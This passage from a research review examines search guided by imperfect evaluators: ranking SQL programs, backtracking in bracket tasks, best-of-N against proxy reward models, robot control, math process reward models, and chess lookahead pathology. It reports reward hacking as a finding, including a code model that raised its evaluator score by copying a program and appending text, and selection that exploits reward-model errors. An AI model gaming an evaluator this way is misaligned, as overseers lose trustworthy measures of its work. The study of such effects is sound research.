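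GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 67 per cent of the Spider pairs correctly when given only the programs. Its accuracy rose to 90.0 per cent on Spider and 89.2 per cent on Bird when the researchers ran each program, gave the model the result and rejected programs that crashed. In the simulation, tree search began to outperform the other methods at about this accuracy. With the real evaluator, it scored 66.0 per cent on Spider and 22.7 per cent on Bird, about the same as best-of-5 (67.0 and 22.3 per cent). None of the language-model evaluators gave tree search or iterative correction a significant advantage over best-of-5.

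One likely reason is that the test pairs came from best-of-5 runs, while tree search also visits other programs. Another is that the simulated evaluator made a fresh random error at each call, whereas a real evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes. With another evaluator, a fine-tuned CodeLlama, tree search failed on 28 Spider questions that best-of-5 solved. In 17 of these, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct program. Chen and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search explored little else.

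In iterative correction on GSM8K, the search exploited such an evaluator. When CodeLlama judged its own revisions, accuracy fell to 10.2 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for a single attempt. The model often copied the program it was meant to fix and added an explanation in English. The explanation raised the score because it shared words with the problem, but it also stopped the program from running. Rejecting programs that failed to run and showing the evaluator the results of the rest raised accuracy to 42.2 per cent.

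### Erasing more than the last step

To study backtracking, Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced 32-symbol strings of round and square brackets. It made no errors on strings like those in its training data, but it sometimes failed on prefixes with unusually many square brackets. They collected prefixes after which the model had written a wrong bracket and let it try again, with or without erasing some symbols first.

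| Symbols erased | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Erasing one symbol hardly helps because the unfamiliar text before it makes another mistake likely. But the original prompts filled at least 25 of the 32 positions, so erasing eight symbols must also have removed part of the prompt. A user who needs the prompt to stay intact could not get the full improvement.

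In that test, the researchers knew where the errors were. They then trained a one-layer network on 792 labelled strings to detect errors from the language model's internal state. It classified about 93 per cent of held-out strings correctly. With up to four backtracks of six symbols each, it raised accuracy on the difficult prefixes to 92.1 per cent. The improvement was smaller on 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, though the model could already complete most of these prompts without backtracking. Four backtracks of four symbols reduced failures from 240 to 179, or from 462 to 200 when the model sampled without excluding unlikely symbols.

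A second experiment compared a trained evaluator with a perfect one. CodeLlama-7B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The experiment measured the number of distinct, correct test cases as a share of the 800 requested.

| Evaluator | Different correct test cases |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Random verdicts | 66.3% |
| Trained | 71.4% |
| Perfect | 71.9% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 4 percentage points, so in this setting even the advantage of a perfect evaluator over none could be due to chance. The trained evaluator's benefit was clearer when the base model sampled more randomly, raising the share from 26.9 to 44.0 per cent. Allowing ten backtracks instead of four did not improve the results, even with a perfect evaluator. Botta and colleagues suspect that the base model limited the results, because it can make new mistakes whenever it rewrites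 text. If so, a more accurate evaluator would help little on this task.

### What backtracking costs

VGB, the random walk that tolerates constant error factors in theory, also did well with trained evaluators in experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues. They first used the task with the letters a, b and c, in which an output is good if it contains no c, and scored finished outputs exactly. For outputs of 5 to 10 letters, VGB came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. With well-trained evaluators, the number of steps grew roughly as H², as the theory predicts, but with little training data it could grow considerably faster.

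Another task used binary digits in blocks of four or five. The base model writes all digits of a block at random except the last, which is 1 if the number of ones before it is odd and 0 otherwise. An output is good if every block ends in 0, so the last random digit of each block determines whether that block is correct. To score that digit, the evaluator would have to work out whether the number of ones is odd or even, which is notoriously hard for a neural network to learn. Once the model writes the final digit, the evaluator can detect a mistake by checking whether that digit is 1.

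A sampler that never goes back chooses the decisive digits by chance, so it gets ten blocks right on average once in 1,024 attempts. VGB can erase a digit as soon as the next one reveals the mistake. With eight to ten blocks, it found good outputs in less computing time than step-by-step sampling with restarts, except at the earliest stages of the evaluator's training. Its advantage grew with the number of blocks. The theorems don't cover this case, because the evaluator gives positive scores to dead ends, but these dead ends are only one step deep.

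Rohatgi and colleagues also used a bracket task, in which a transformer had to complete a prefix that was difficult for it. They drew 3,000 completions with each method. Each completion had 17 steps, and the trained evaluator scored both partial and finished outputs.

| Method | Steps per completion | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
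| Step-by-step guided sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 continuations at each step | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 continuations at each step | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB raised accuracy from 58.0 to 93.2 per cent, but took 23 times as many steps as guided sampling without backtracking. With exact values, the walk would be equally likely to go forward or back, and would need 17², or 289, steps on average to reach a leaf. The observed 393 is only about a third more. The version with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, avoided most of these steps, but it no longer matched the target distribution better than step-by-step sampling did.

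Choosing the best of 8 continuations was more accurate than VGB and took fewer steps, but it produced few distinct answers. Increasing the number of continuations from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points and left a single correct completion. The drop in accuracy is consistent with exploitation of the evaluator's errors.

Whether backtracking is worth the extra steps depends on whether an exact checker is available. Brackets are easy to check, so one could repeat step-by-step sampling until a completion passes, which would take about 17/0.58, or 29, steps on average. VGB with the same final check would take about 420, and blind sampling about 610. Simple restarts therefore take the fewest steps here to produce one correct completion. VGB is more useful when there is no exact checker, or when the outputs have to follow the target distribution.

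To test the second use, Rohatgi and colleagues scored finished outputs exactly and compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in the target distribution. VGB was more accurate than step-by-step sampling on all 12 prefixes they tried. Blind sampling with an exact checker has no bias, but VGB took up to 56 per cent fewer steps, and was faster by this measure on 10 of the 12 prefixes.

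The results on ordinary text were more modest. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths by 24 per cent compared with step-by-step sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of object tested and in variety. VGB was also more accurate when finished outputs had no exact check, but only if the evaluator used the average of the model's internal states over the whole partial output. The advantage disappeared when it used only the state at the last token.

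Another test needed no trained evaluator. The model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and the evaluator rejected any prefix that contained one. Step-by-step sampling can then reach a prefix with no natural continuation that avoids "e", and in one case it misspelled "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". When GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of sentences, it more often judged the one from VGB to be more coherent.

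### Selection against a stand-in for true quality

Exploitation of human preferences is hard to measure because each measurement requires many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a small model to select answers and the large one to measure the quality of those answers.

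They expressed the strength of selection as a divergence K, which measures how far the selected outputs depart from the base model's distribution. For best-of-N, K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d = √K, average true quality, measured from the base model's average, followed

R = d × (α − βd).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the loss from exploitation. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the score assigned by the small model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

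Because K grows only as the logarithm of N, small changes in the coefficients can shift the best N greatly. Quality peaks at N = 150 if α/β is 4, at 1,400 if it is 5 and at 22,000 if it is 6. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which made exploitation weaker. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger base model had higher initial quality and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same K.

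These were GPT-3 models, so the exact coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. Even with newer models, the large reward model may share errors with the small ones, and the experiment would count those shared errors as true quality. The experiment also can't detect differences between the large model's scores and what people want.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the quality of different answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from selection is at most

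σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, and the best of n normally distributed values is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. A curve of this general form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the experiments.

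The limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. The largest data set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If nothing learned from one prompt carried over to another, 2pM would be 600 and the limit would be 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons per prompt would raise the limit to 4.2σ.

The theory also implies that selection beyond a K of about ln(pM) brings no guaranteed benefit and risks exploitation. For best-of-N, the useful number of candidates therefore grows as a power of M, with an exponent between one half and one, according to the proofs. The theory's formula levels off instead of falling as Gao and colleagues' does, so it doesn't predict how much quality is lost by searching too far.

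### Injected errors in a robot's evaluator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tests controlled evaluator errors in robot control. A neural network proposed N short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. The evaluator predicted the result of each in a physics simulator and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the first five control steps of the highest-scoring sequence before choosing again, so an episode could include 40 choices. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the evaluator's predictions. One shifted the positions of objects at random, typically by about 10 centimetres along each axis, and the other two made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly in the evaluator's simulator.

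Across 60 test cases with ten runs each, and averaged over the three kinds of error, the results were:

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty evaluator | 75 candidates, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, search with the faulty evaluators achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Safe completion also varied with the type of error. It was 48.7 per cent when the simulated arm responded too weakly, 47.8 per cent when it responded too strongly and 44.5 per cent with position errors, which is hardly better than no search.

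Results on some groups of tasks got worse as N grew. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at N = 30 to 70 per cent at N = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. With position errors, the success rate for handing over a soda fell from 50 per cent at N = 5 to 10 per cent at N = 75. The researchers chose these examples because they show the effect strongly, and the soda figures come from only ten runs each. A frying-pan task is more convincing because the researchers also measured the true score of each selected movement. As N rose from 5 to 75, the average predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while the true score stayed close to zero. With a perfect evaluator, the search solved this task every time.

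"Perfect" here means only that the evaluator correctly predicts the next five control steps. Soft best-of-N with one of the faulty evaluators gave 53.0 per cent safe completion, compared with 49.8 per cent for ordinary best-of-N with the perfect evaluator. The difference may be due to chance, but even an exact short-term score does not measure final success exactly.

### Thresholds in theory and in experiments

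Chen and colleagues' tree search overtook its rivals as the simulated error rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent. It is probably a coincidence that this is close to the threshold for independent false acceptances, which is 1/b for b continuations per step, or 20 per cent with five continuations. The theory concerns running time, whereas this tree search stopped as soon as its list contained a finished program, and a poor evaluator made that program wrong more often.

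The ceiling on resampling is more relevant, and it falls as correct outputs become rarer. If the base model had a 62 per cent chance of solving each Spider question, an evaluator that accepts 90 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of wrong ones would give a ceiling of 94 per cent. On Bird, where the model's success rate is 16 per cent, the same calculation gives 63 per cent. Real questions vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but the same error rates could be adequate for Spider and poor for Bird.

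Longer outputs also give an evaluator more chances to make mistakes. Botta and colleagues' evaluator for test cases was right on 96 per cent of held-out prefixes, and it checked the text after every token, for up to 384 tokens. If it wrongly rejected 4 per cent of good prefixes, it would raise about 15 false alarms in a 384-token output, far more than the four backtracks allowed. This may be why the search did better when it backtracked only if the evaluator gave a prefix less than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. The share of distinct correct test cases was 71.4 per cent with that cutoff and 67.6 per cent with a cutoff of 50 per cent.

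An evaluator's error rate among the outputs it selects can also change with search size, even on one task. In the robot study, the researchers took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and applied a strict rule to the first N candidates. The rule chose only among movements that the evaluator predicted to be safe. With position errors, it chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75.

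## Experiments with learned evaluators on reasoning tasks

In practice, researchers neither choose a trained evaluator's errors nor know all of them, but they can measure how well it guides a search by using math problems with known answers that are withheld from the search. They usually compare guided search with best-of-N or voting methods, which choose only among finished outputs. A majority vote picks the most common final answer, and a weighted vote picks the answer whose outputs have the highest total score. Guidance greatly improved results in some experiments but made no difference or worsened them in others, sometimes with the same evaluator.

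### One evaluator in four studies

Four teams tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter process evaluator for mathematics. Puri and colleagues used it to guide a particle method. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used it with beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and several other procedures. *Beyond the Frontier* compared existing methods with new ones that can return to earlier prefixes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied it to a model that writes very long solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

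| Study | Base model | Problems | Budget | Choice among finished outputs | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 64 outputs | 58.6 (best-of-N) | 74.4 (particles) |
| Puri and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64 outputs | 83.0 (best-of-N) | 87.0 (particles) |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23 problem sets | 8 outputs, or a beam of 4 with 6 continuations each | 72.7 (best-of-N) | 71.9 (beam) |
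| *Beyond the Frontier* | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 problem sets | 32 outputs | 52.6 (best-of-N) | 52.1 (beam), 51.9 (particles) |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 4 competitions | 256 outputs | 39.8 (weighted vote) | 40.2 (beam) |

Only Puri and colleagues found a clear gain, and one of their base models was the one Cinquin and colleagues used. With Llama-3.1-8B, the particle method of Puri and colleagues needed only 8 outputs to match the accuracy that a set of independent beam searches reached with 128. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved only one more problem than best-of-N on the 30-problem AIME 2024, an American high-school competition.

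Sampling instead of maximizing does not fully explain the difference, because the ordinary particle method in *Beyond the Frontier* did no better than best-of-N. The baselines also differed. In *Beyond the Frontier*, best-of-32 raised MATH-500 accuracy from 76.0 per cent for one attempt to 86.4 per cent. In Puri and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-64 raised it only from 49.9 to 58.6 per cent, so guidance had more room to help.

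In the other studies, much of the possible gain was lost when choosing the final output. Cinquin and colleagues found that at least one of eight outputs was correct on 79.8 per cent of problems, 7 percentage points more than best-of-8 solved. In *Beyond the Frontier*, at least one of 32 outputs was correct on 67.0 per cent of problems, while best-of-32 solved 52.6 per cent. With an exact checker, blind sampling would have solved more problems than any of the guided searches.

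### When pruning loses to independent samples

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with independent sampling and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished output was correct. This measure isolates the damage from pruning because a bad final choice cannot lower it. They tested a value evaluator and a step evaluator, which judges whether each step is correct. The table shows beam search's advantage over independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath-7B on the MATH problems, which have five difficulty levels.

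| Difficulty | Value evaluator, 1 output | Value evaluator, 32 outputs | Step evaluator, 1 output | Step evaluator, 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guidance helped at every level with one output but hurt at every level with 32, even though the search generated eight candidates for every path it kept. Generating more candidates per path did not help and sometimes lowered the success rate.

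Yu and colleagues examined the first selection step with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one candidate from which the base model could reach the right answer. But the rate at which the evaluator kept such a candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Independent sampling avoids this problem because no ranking step can discard all the good candidates at once.

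The same researchers tested a remedy, described by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*. They gave a value network ten variants of its last layer, which tend to agree on familiar text and disagree on unfamiliar text. To select a candidate, the search draws a random combination of the variants and keeps the candidate that this combination scores highest. It repeats this until it has enough candidates. A promising candidate with an uncertain score therefore has a chance of surviving. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the share of problems with at least one correct output was:

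| Method | 1 output | 8 outputs | 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 outputs, the remedy removes nearly all of the loss but does no better than independent sampling. Yu and colleagues add that it does not help on the harder MATH problems, where the value network is too inaccurate.

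### Easy and hard problems

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that beam search could over-optimize an evaluator's score on easy problems, so that more search made the chosen answers worse. Beam search helped more on problems of medium difficulty, so they varied how they used computation from problem to problem. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), this took a quarter of the extra computation that best-of-N needed.

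Yu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their losses from large searches were smallest on easy problems, but the two studies measured different failures. The base model is usually right on an easy problem, so even a badly pruned set of 32 outputs tends to include a correct answer. If the evaluator must also choose one answer, a strong search has little to gain on such a problem and may find a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates.

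On the hardest problems, the base model rarely writes a good continuation for guided search to select, and its attempts include few successes from which an evaluator could learn. Wang and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their training problems because all 56 attempts at each had failed. In *Beyond the Frontier*, the new methods solved 19.3 and 20.0 per cent of AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20.7 per cent for best-of-32.

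### Accuracy early in an output

Tree search, unlike best-of-N, relies on scores for the first few steps. Cinquin and colleagues measured how well the score of a partial solution correlated with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps before the end. Procedures that relied heavily on the scores of single steps did badly. Best-first search, which stops at the first solution it finishes, solved 46.0 per cent of problems. A greedy search that kept the best of 20 continuations at each step solved 71.2 per cent, slightly fewer than when it chose from 6. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

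Part of the decline in correlation is unavoidable, however, because the final answer also depends on steps that the base model has not written yet. In the small tree for solving 2(x + 3) = 14, the correlation between the exact value function and correctness is 0.75 after the first step, 0.92 after the second and 1 at the end. A lower correlation early on is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator judges early steps less accurately, and comparing its scores with the true values is a better test.

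Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared evaluators' scores for partial solutions with estimates of their true values, using Mistral-7B's solutions to GSM8K problems. They estimated the true values from 256 sampled solutions per problem. An outcome evaluator had a root-mean-square error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network they trained to predict the values directly had an error of 0.26. With errors of this size, a partial solution that succeeds 30 per cent of the time could easily score lower than one that never succeeds. Some of the measured error probably comes from the estimates of the true values, because few of the sampled solutions share a long prefix.

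Lee and colleagues also found that process evaluators trained on automatic labels reject too many good steps. The usual labelling method has a model complete the solution several times from the end of a step, and marks the whole step as wrong if every completion fails. Even if the error is only in the last few words, the evaluator learns to give the correct beginning a low score too. In one example, two wrong steps scored 0.710 and 0.661, and two correct steps scored 0.657 and 0.648. A search that kept the two highest-scoring steps would discard both correct ones, one of them by 0.004.

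Best-of-N can tolerate false rejections as long as one good output scores well, but a search that prunes may not recover from them. An evaluator that performs well in best-of-N tests may therefore guide such a search poorly.

### Outputs unlike the training data

Learned evaluators are usually less accurate on text that differs from their training data. Cinquin and colleagues found higher correlations on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the evaluator's training problems, than on other problem sets. The difference persisted until about 30 steps before the end of a solution, where both correlations were low.

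Yu and colleagues tested this by leaving one difficulty level out of the training data. With 32 outputs and the value evaluator, beam search's disadvantage grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5. With the step evaluator, it grew by only one to two points, but that evaluator had done much worse to begin with.

The form of the solutions also matters. Wang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter process evaluators on long solutions in which the base model often expresses doubt about its work and revises it. Guided search with either one was only 0.4 points more accurate than a weighted vote, which is within the margin of error. The advantage was 2.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator trained on such solutions, so the training data apparently mattered more than the evaluator's size.

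An evaluator may also have learned from a different base model than the one it guides. *Beyond the Frontier* points out that the training labels may record whether a stronger model could complete a partial solution. The evaluator can then predict those labels well and still overrate partial solutions that the model it guides is unlikely to finish.

### Maximizing, sampling and going back

The theory of sampling suggests that a search should be able to undo its mistakes. *Beyond the Frontier* tests this with learned evaluators by keeping earlier prefixes available for later steps.

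Keeping lower-scoring prefixes in the pool does not ensure that the search will return to them. Suppose the search always extends the eight highest-scoring prefixes and leaves those eight in the pool. Every prefix it passed over scores no higher than these eight, so the next top eight can include only these eight and their new continuations.

One of the new methods avoids this by ranking only a random part of the pool at each step. The size of this part depends on the average score. When scores are low, the search samples fewer prefixes, so a neglected one has less competition. The other method is a particle method that resamples from both old and new prefixes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average results on four sets of mathematical problems were:

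| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.1% | 779 |
| Best-of-32 | 52.6% | 24,865 |
| Beam search | 52.1% | 35,254 |
| Particle method | 51.9% | 30,382 |
| Particle method with old prefixes | 53.8% | 17,266 |
| Ranking a random part of the pool | 54.7% | 16,314 |

The gains over best-of-32 are modest, but the new methods used about a third fewer tokens. With another base model, Phi-4-mini, they solved 48.7 and 47.8 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for best-of-32.

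Tests of individual components support the explanation. The particle method solved 53.8 per cent of problems when it could return to old prefixes and 51.1 per cent when it could not, with the same score weighting and nearly the same number of tokens. Ranking a random subset of the pool solved 54.7 per cent, while ranking the whole pool solved 51.6 per cent with slightly more tokens.

Yu and colleagues also found that selecting candidates at random, weighted by their chance of being the best, worked better than always keeping those with the highest chance. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes a method that instead keeps partial solutions if they remain competitive when their scores shift within a plausible range of error. It reports average improvements of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary guided search.

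Wang and colleagues maximized scores at each step and still gained from guidance, but their search made few choices. It chose among blocks of 4,096 tokens, so an average output of about 11,000 tokens required only about three choices. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy. This fits the theory that each additional choice can amplify the evaluator's errors, although short blocks may also be harder to judge. Guidance improved accuracy when the search ended with a weighted vote, in which one overrated output has limited influence, but not when it ended by picking the highest-scoring output.

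### What counts as an equal budget

Many comparisons count outputs, which can hide large differences in computation. Wei and colleagues propose a rough formula for the cost of one problem:

cost ≈ 2 × P_b × T_b + 2 × P_e × T_e + cost of exact checks,

where P is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens processed, and the subscripts stand for the base model and the evaluator.

Puri and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B with 64 particles solved 74.4 per cent of MATH-500, while the 70-billion-parameter version solved 65.7 per cent with a single attempt per problem. If all outputs are equally long and the 7-billion-parameter evaluator reads each token once, then by the formula the smaller model's search uses about 14 times as much computation as the larger model's single attempt. Comparing the search with best-of-64 is fairer, because best-of-64 also uses the evaluator.

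Wang and colleagues estimate that the evaluator uses far less than 1 per cent of the computation because it scores only the ends of blocks. But the evaluator must read each block to score its end. By the formula, an evaluator as large as the base model that reads every token once needs about as many operations as the base model, although it takes less time because it can read many tokens in parallel. Undercounting these operations weakens comparisons with a plain majority vote, which uses no evaluator, but not with a weighted vote, which also uses one.

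Yu and colleagues compared guided search with unguided sampling at the same number of finished outputs, a comparison that strongly favours guided search. On GSM8K, guided search solved 75.4 per cent of problems with one output, while a single unguided attempt solved 52.9 per cent. But guided search wrote eight candidates for each step of its output. Eight independent attempts require a similar amount of text, and at least one of them was correct on 84.7 per cent of problems. At this budget, guidance is therefore useful only when there is no exact checker to pick out a correct attempt.

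Search can also use much of its computation on near-duplicates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most continuations from the same prefix were almost identical in meaning. They extended fewer candidates where the options were alike. With the model Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this reduced the tokens used by one version of Monte Carlo tree search from 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88 to 89 per cent.

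*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) makes a stricter comparison for models that write text by gradually filling in masked words. It counts calls to the generator and the evaluator against the same budget. Wei and colleagues' survey reports gains of 10 to 40 per cent from Monte Carlo tree search in mathematics and programming, but these are gains over a single attempt, so they include the benefit of making more attempts.

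### Higher scores and passing tests

Even with equal budgets, a higher-scoring answer isn't necessarily better. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, describe a search that tries to predict which opening of a solution is worth pursuing. It generates several 100-token openings, completes each many times and scores the results. For each opening, it fits a normal curve to the top tenth of the scores and uses it to predict the highest score the full budget would produce, whereas the value function predicts the average score. It then spends the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction.

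In one test with Llama-3.2-1B and 300 outputs per problem, tail-guided search's highest scores on the AIME 2024 problems added up to 59.5, compared with 36.9 for best-of-300. The paper's totals for AIME 2024 are inconsistent with one another, but tail-guided search scores higher in every comparison. All these scores come from the reward model that guided the search, so a search that exploited the model's errors would also score well. The results show that the method finds high-scoring answers efficiently, which would help users if those answers were also more often correct. Li and colleagues leave the effect of the reward model's errors to future work.

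A similar problem arises with computer programs, which can pass a short set of unit tests and fail a fuller one. Users with weak tests cannot always tell which program is correct, so the ceiling on resampling still applies. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* notes that resampling seems attractive because one could keep generating programs until one is correct. Earlier studies supported this hope by showing that the share of tasks with at least one correct program, whether or not users could identify it, grows steadily with the number of attempts.

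### Models that already backtrack

Current reasoning models backtrack by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying another. This probably reduces the benefit of external guidance. A bad step that the base model can recover from lowers the chance of success by less, so the evaluator has a smaller difference to detect and the search gains less by avoiding the step.

Wang and colleagues tested guided search on small models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. To train the evaluator, they cut solutions to 45,000 problems at random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model complete them. This gave 2.5 million examples, each labelled as correct, incorrect or unfinished. They tested the search on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and one other American competition.

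| Base model | Outputs | Majority vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, a weighted vote with the same evaluator solved 43.2 per cent of the problems. Better voting therefore accounted for more than half of the 6-point gain, and guidance during writing added the other 2.5 points, or about three problems. Choosing blocks at random but keeping the weighted vote lowered accuracy, which confirms that the guidance helped. Some of its benefit may have come from avoiding solutions that never finish, since up to half of the base model's outputs hit the length limit before reaching an answer and the evaluator had learned to recognise such cases.

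The gain was much smaller for the largest model, and on AIME 2025 guided search solved fewer problems than a majority vote (59.6 per cent against 67.0 per cent). Wang and colleagues suggest that this model's solutions were becoming too different from the evaluator's training data, and they recommend retraining the evaluator for stronger models. The number of outputs also fell from 256 to 64, so model size may not be the only reason.

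For Qwen3-32B, a trained evaluator seems to guide search little better than the model's own confidence. Huang, Lyu and colleagues guided beam search with either a process evaluator or the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it gave to its own text. The search solved 86.3 per cent of MATH-500 with the evaluator and 86.7 per cent with the model's confidence, and 33.3 per cent of AIME 2024 with either. With Llama-3.1-8B, search with the evaluator scored about two percentage points higher on each test. A DeepSeek model of the same size as Qwen3-32B, trained to reason at length, solved 77 per cent of AIME 2024 in single attempts, so Qwen3-32B was probably not reasoning at length in these experiments.

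In 2025, better selection among finished answers could still improve accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 69.8 per cent of the problems in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 85.7 per cent. A perfect evaluator could therefore have added about 16 percentage points by choosing among the eight answers, without guiding the steps. There is little public evidence on whether guiding the steps would help the much stronger models of late 2026.

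## Search systems in use: games, translation and theorem proving

Chess programs relied on search with an imperfect evaluator decades before language models existed, and translation programs and theorem provers have done so for years. Some of these systems have run much larger searches than those in the experiments on reasoning tasks. But their developers usually measured results, such as games won or theorems proved, and rarely measured the evaluator's accuracy.

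### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Minimax, the standard search method for two-player games, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It then works back to the current position, giving each earlier position the highest score among its successors if the program is to move and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

Around 1980, Dana Nau, Donald Beal and Judea Pearl found simple games in which a deeper minimax search makes worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology. To see how this can happen, suppose that every position offers two moves and, with perfect play, is either won or lost for the player to move. Suppose also that the evaluator misjudges 1 per cent of positions, independently of one another.

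In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. The search mistakes the lost position for a won one if it misjudges either of them, so the error rate doubles from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. In a won position with only one winning move, misjudging the result of that move usually causes an error, so the rate stays near 1 per cent. If both moves win, the search errs only when it misjudges both resulting positions, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

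In a balanced random game of this kind, 76 per cent of won positions have only one winning move. Every two extra moves of depth therefore multiply a small error rate by about 1.5 (2 × 0.76).

| Depth of search | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 34% |

At depth 20 the search is hardly better than calling every position a win for the player to move, which would be wrong 38 per cent of the time.

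Nau (1982) showed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* that searching further ahead can lead to worse moves. The paper used a game invented by Pearl, played on a board of squares marked 1 or 0 at random. Players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, and the mark on the last square decides the winner. The evaluator counts the ones. Nau tested boards with 14 moves left where one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. A one-move search chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, a six-move search 57 per cent and a twelve-move search 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A thirteen-move search was always right, because it reached boards so small that counting the ones settles the result.

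Deeper searches made worse decisions even though the counts they used were much more reliable near the end of the game. With three moves to go, a one-move search was right 95 per cent of the time.

### Why chess programs improve with depth

Chess programs did not behave like this. Nau noted that the most successful ones searched as deeply as possible, even if that meant using a faster but less accurate evaluator. One difference is that a strong chess position tends to lead to other strong positions, whereas in Pearl's game the true values of neighbouring positions are independent.

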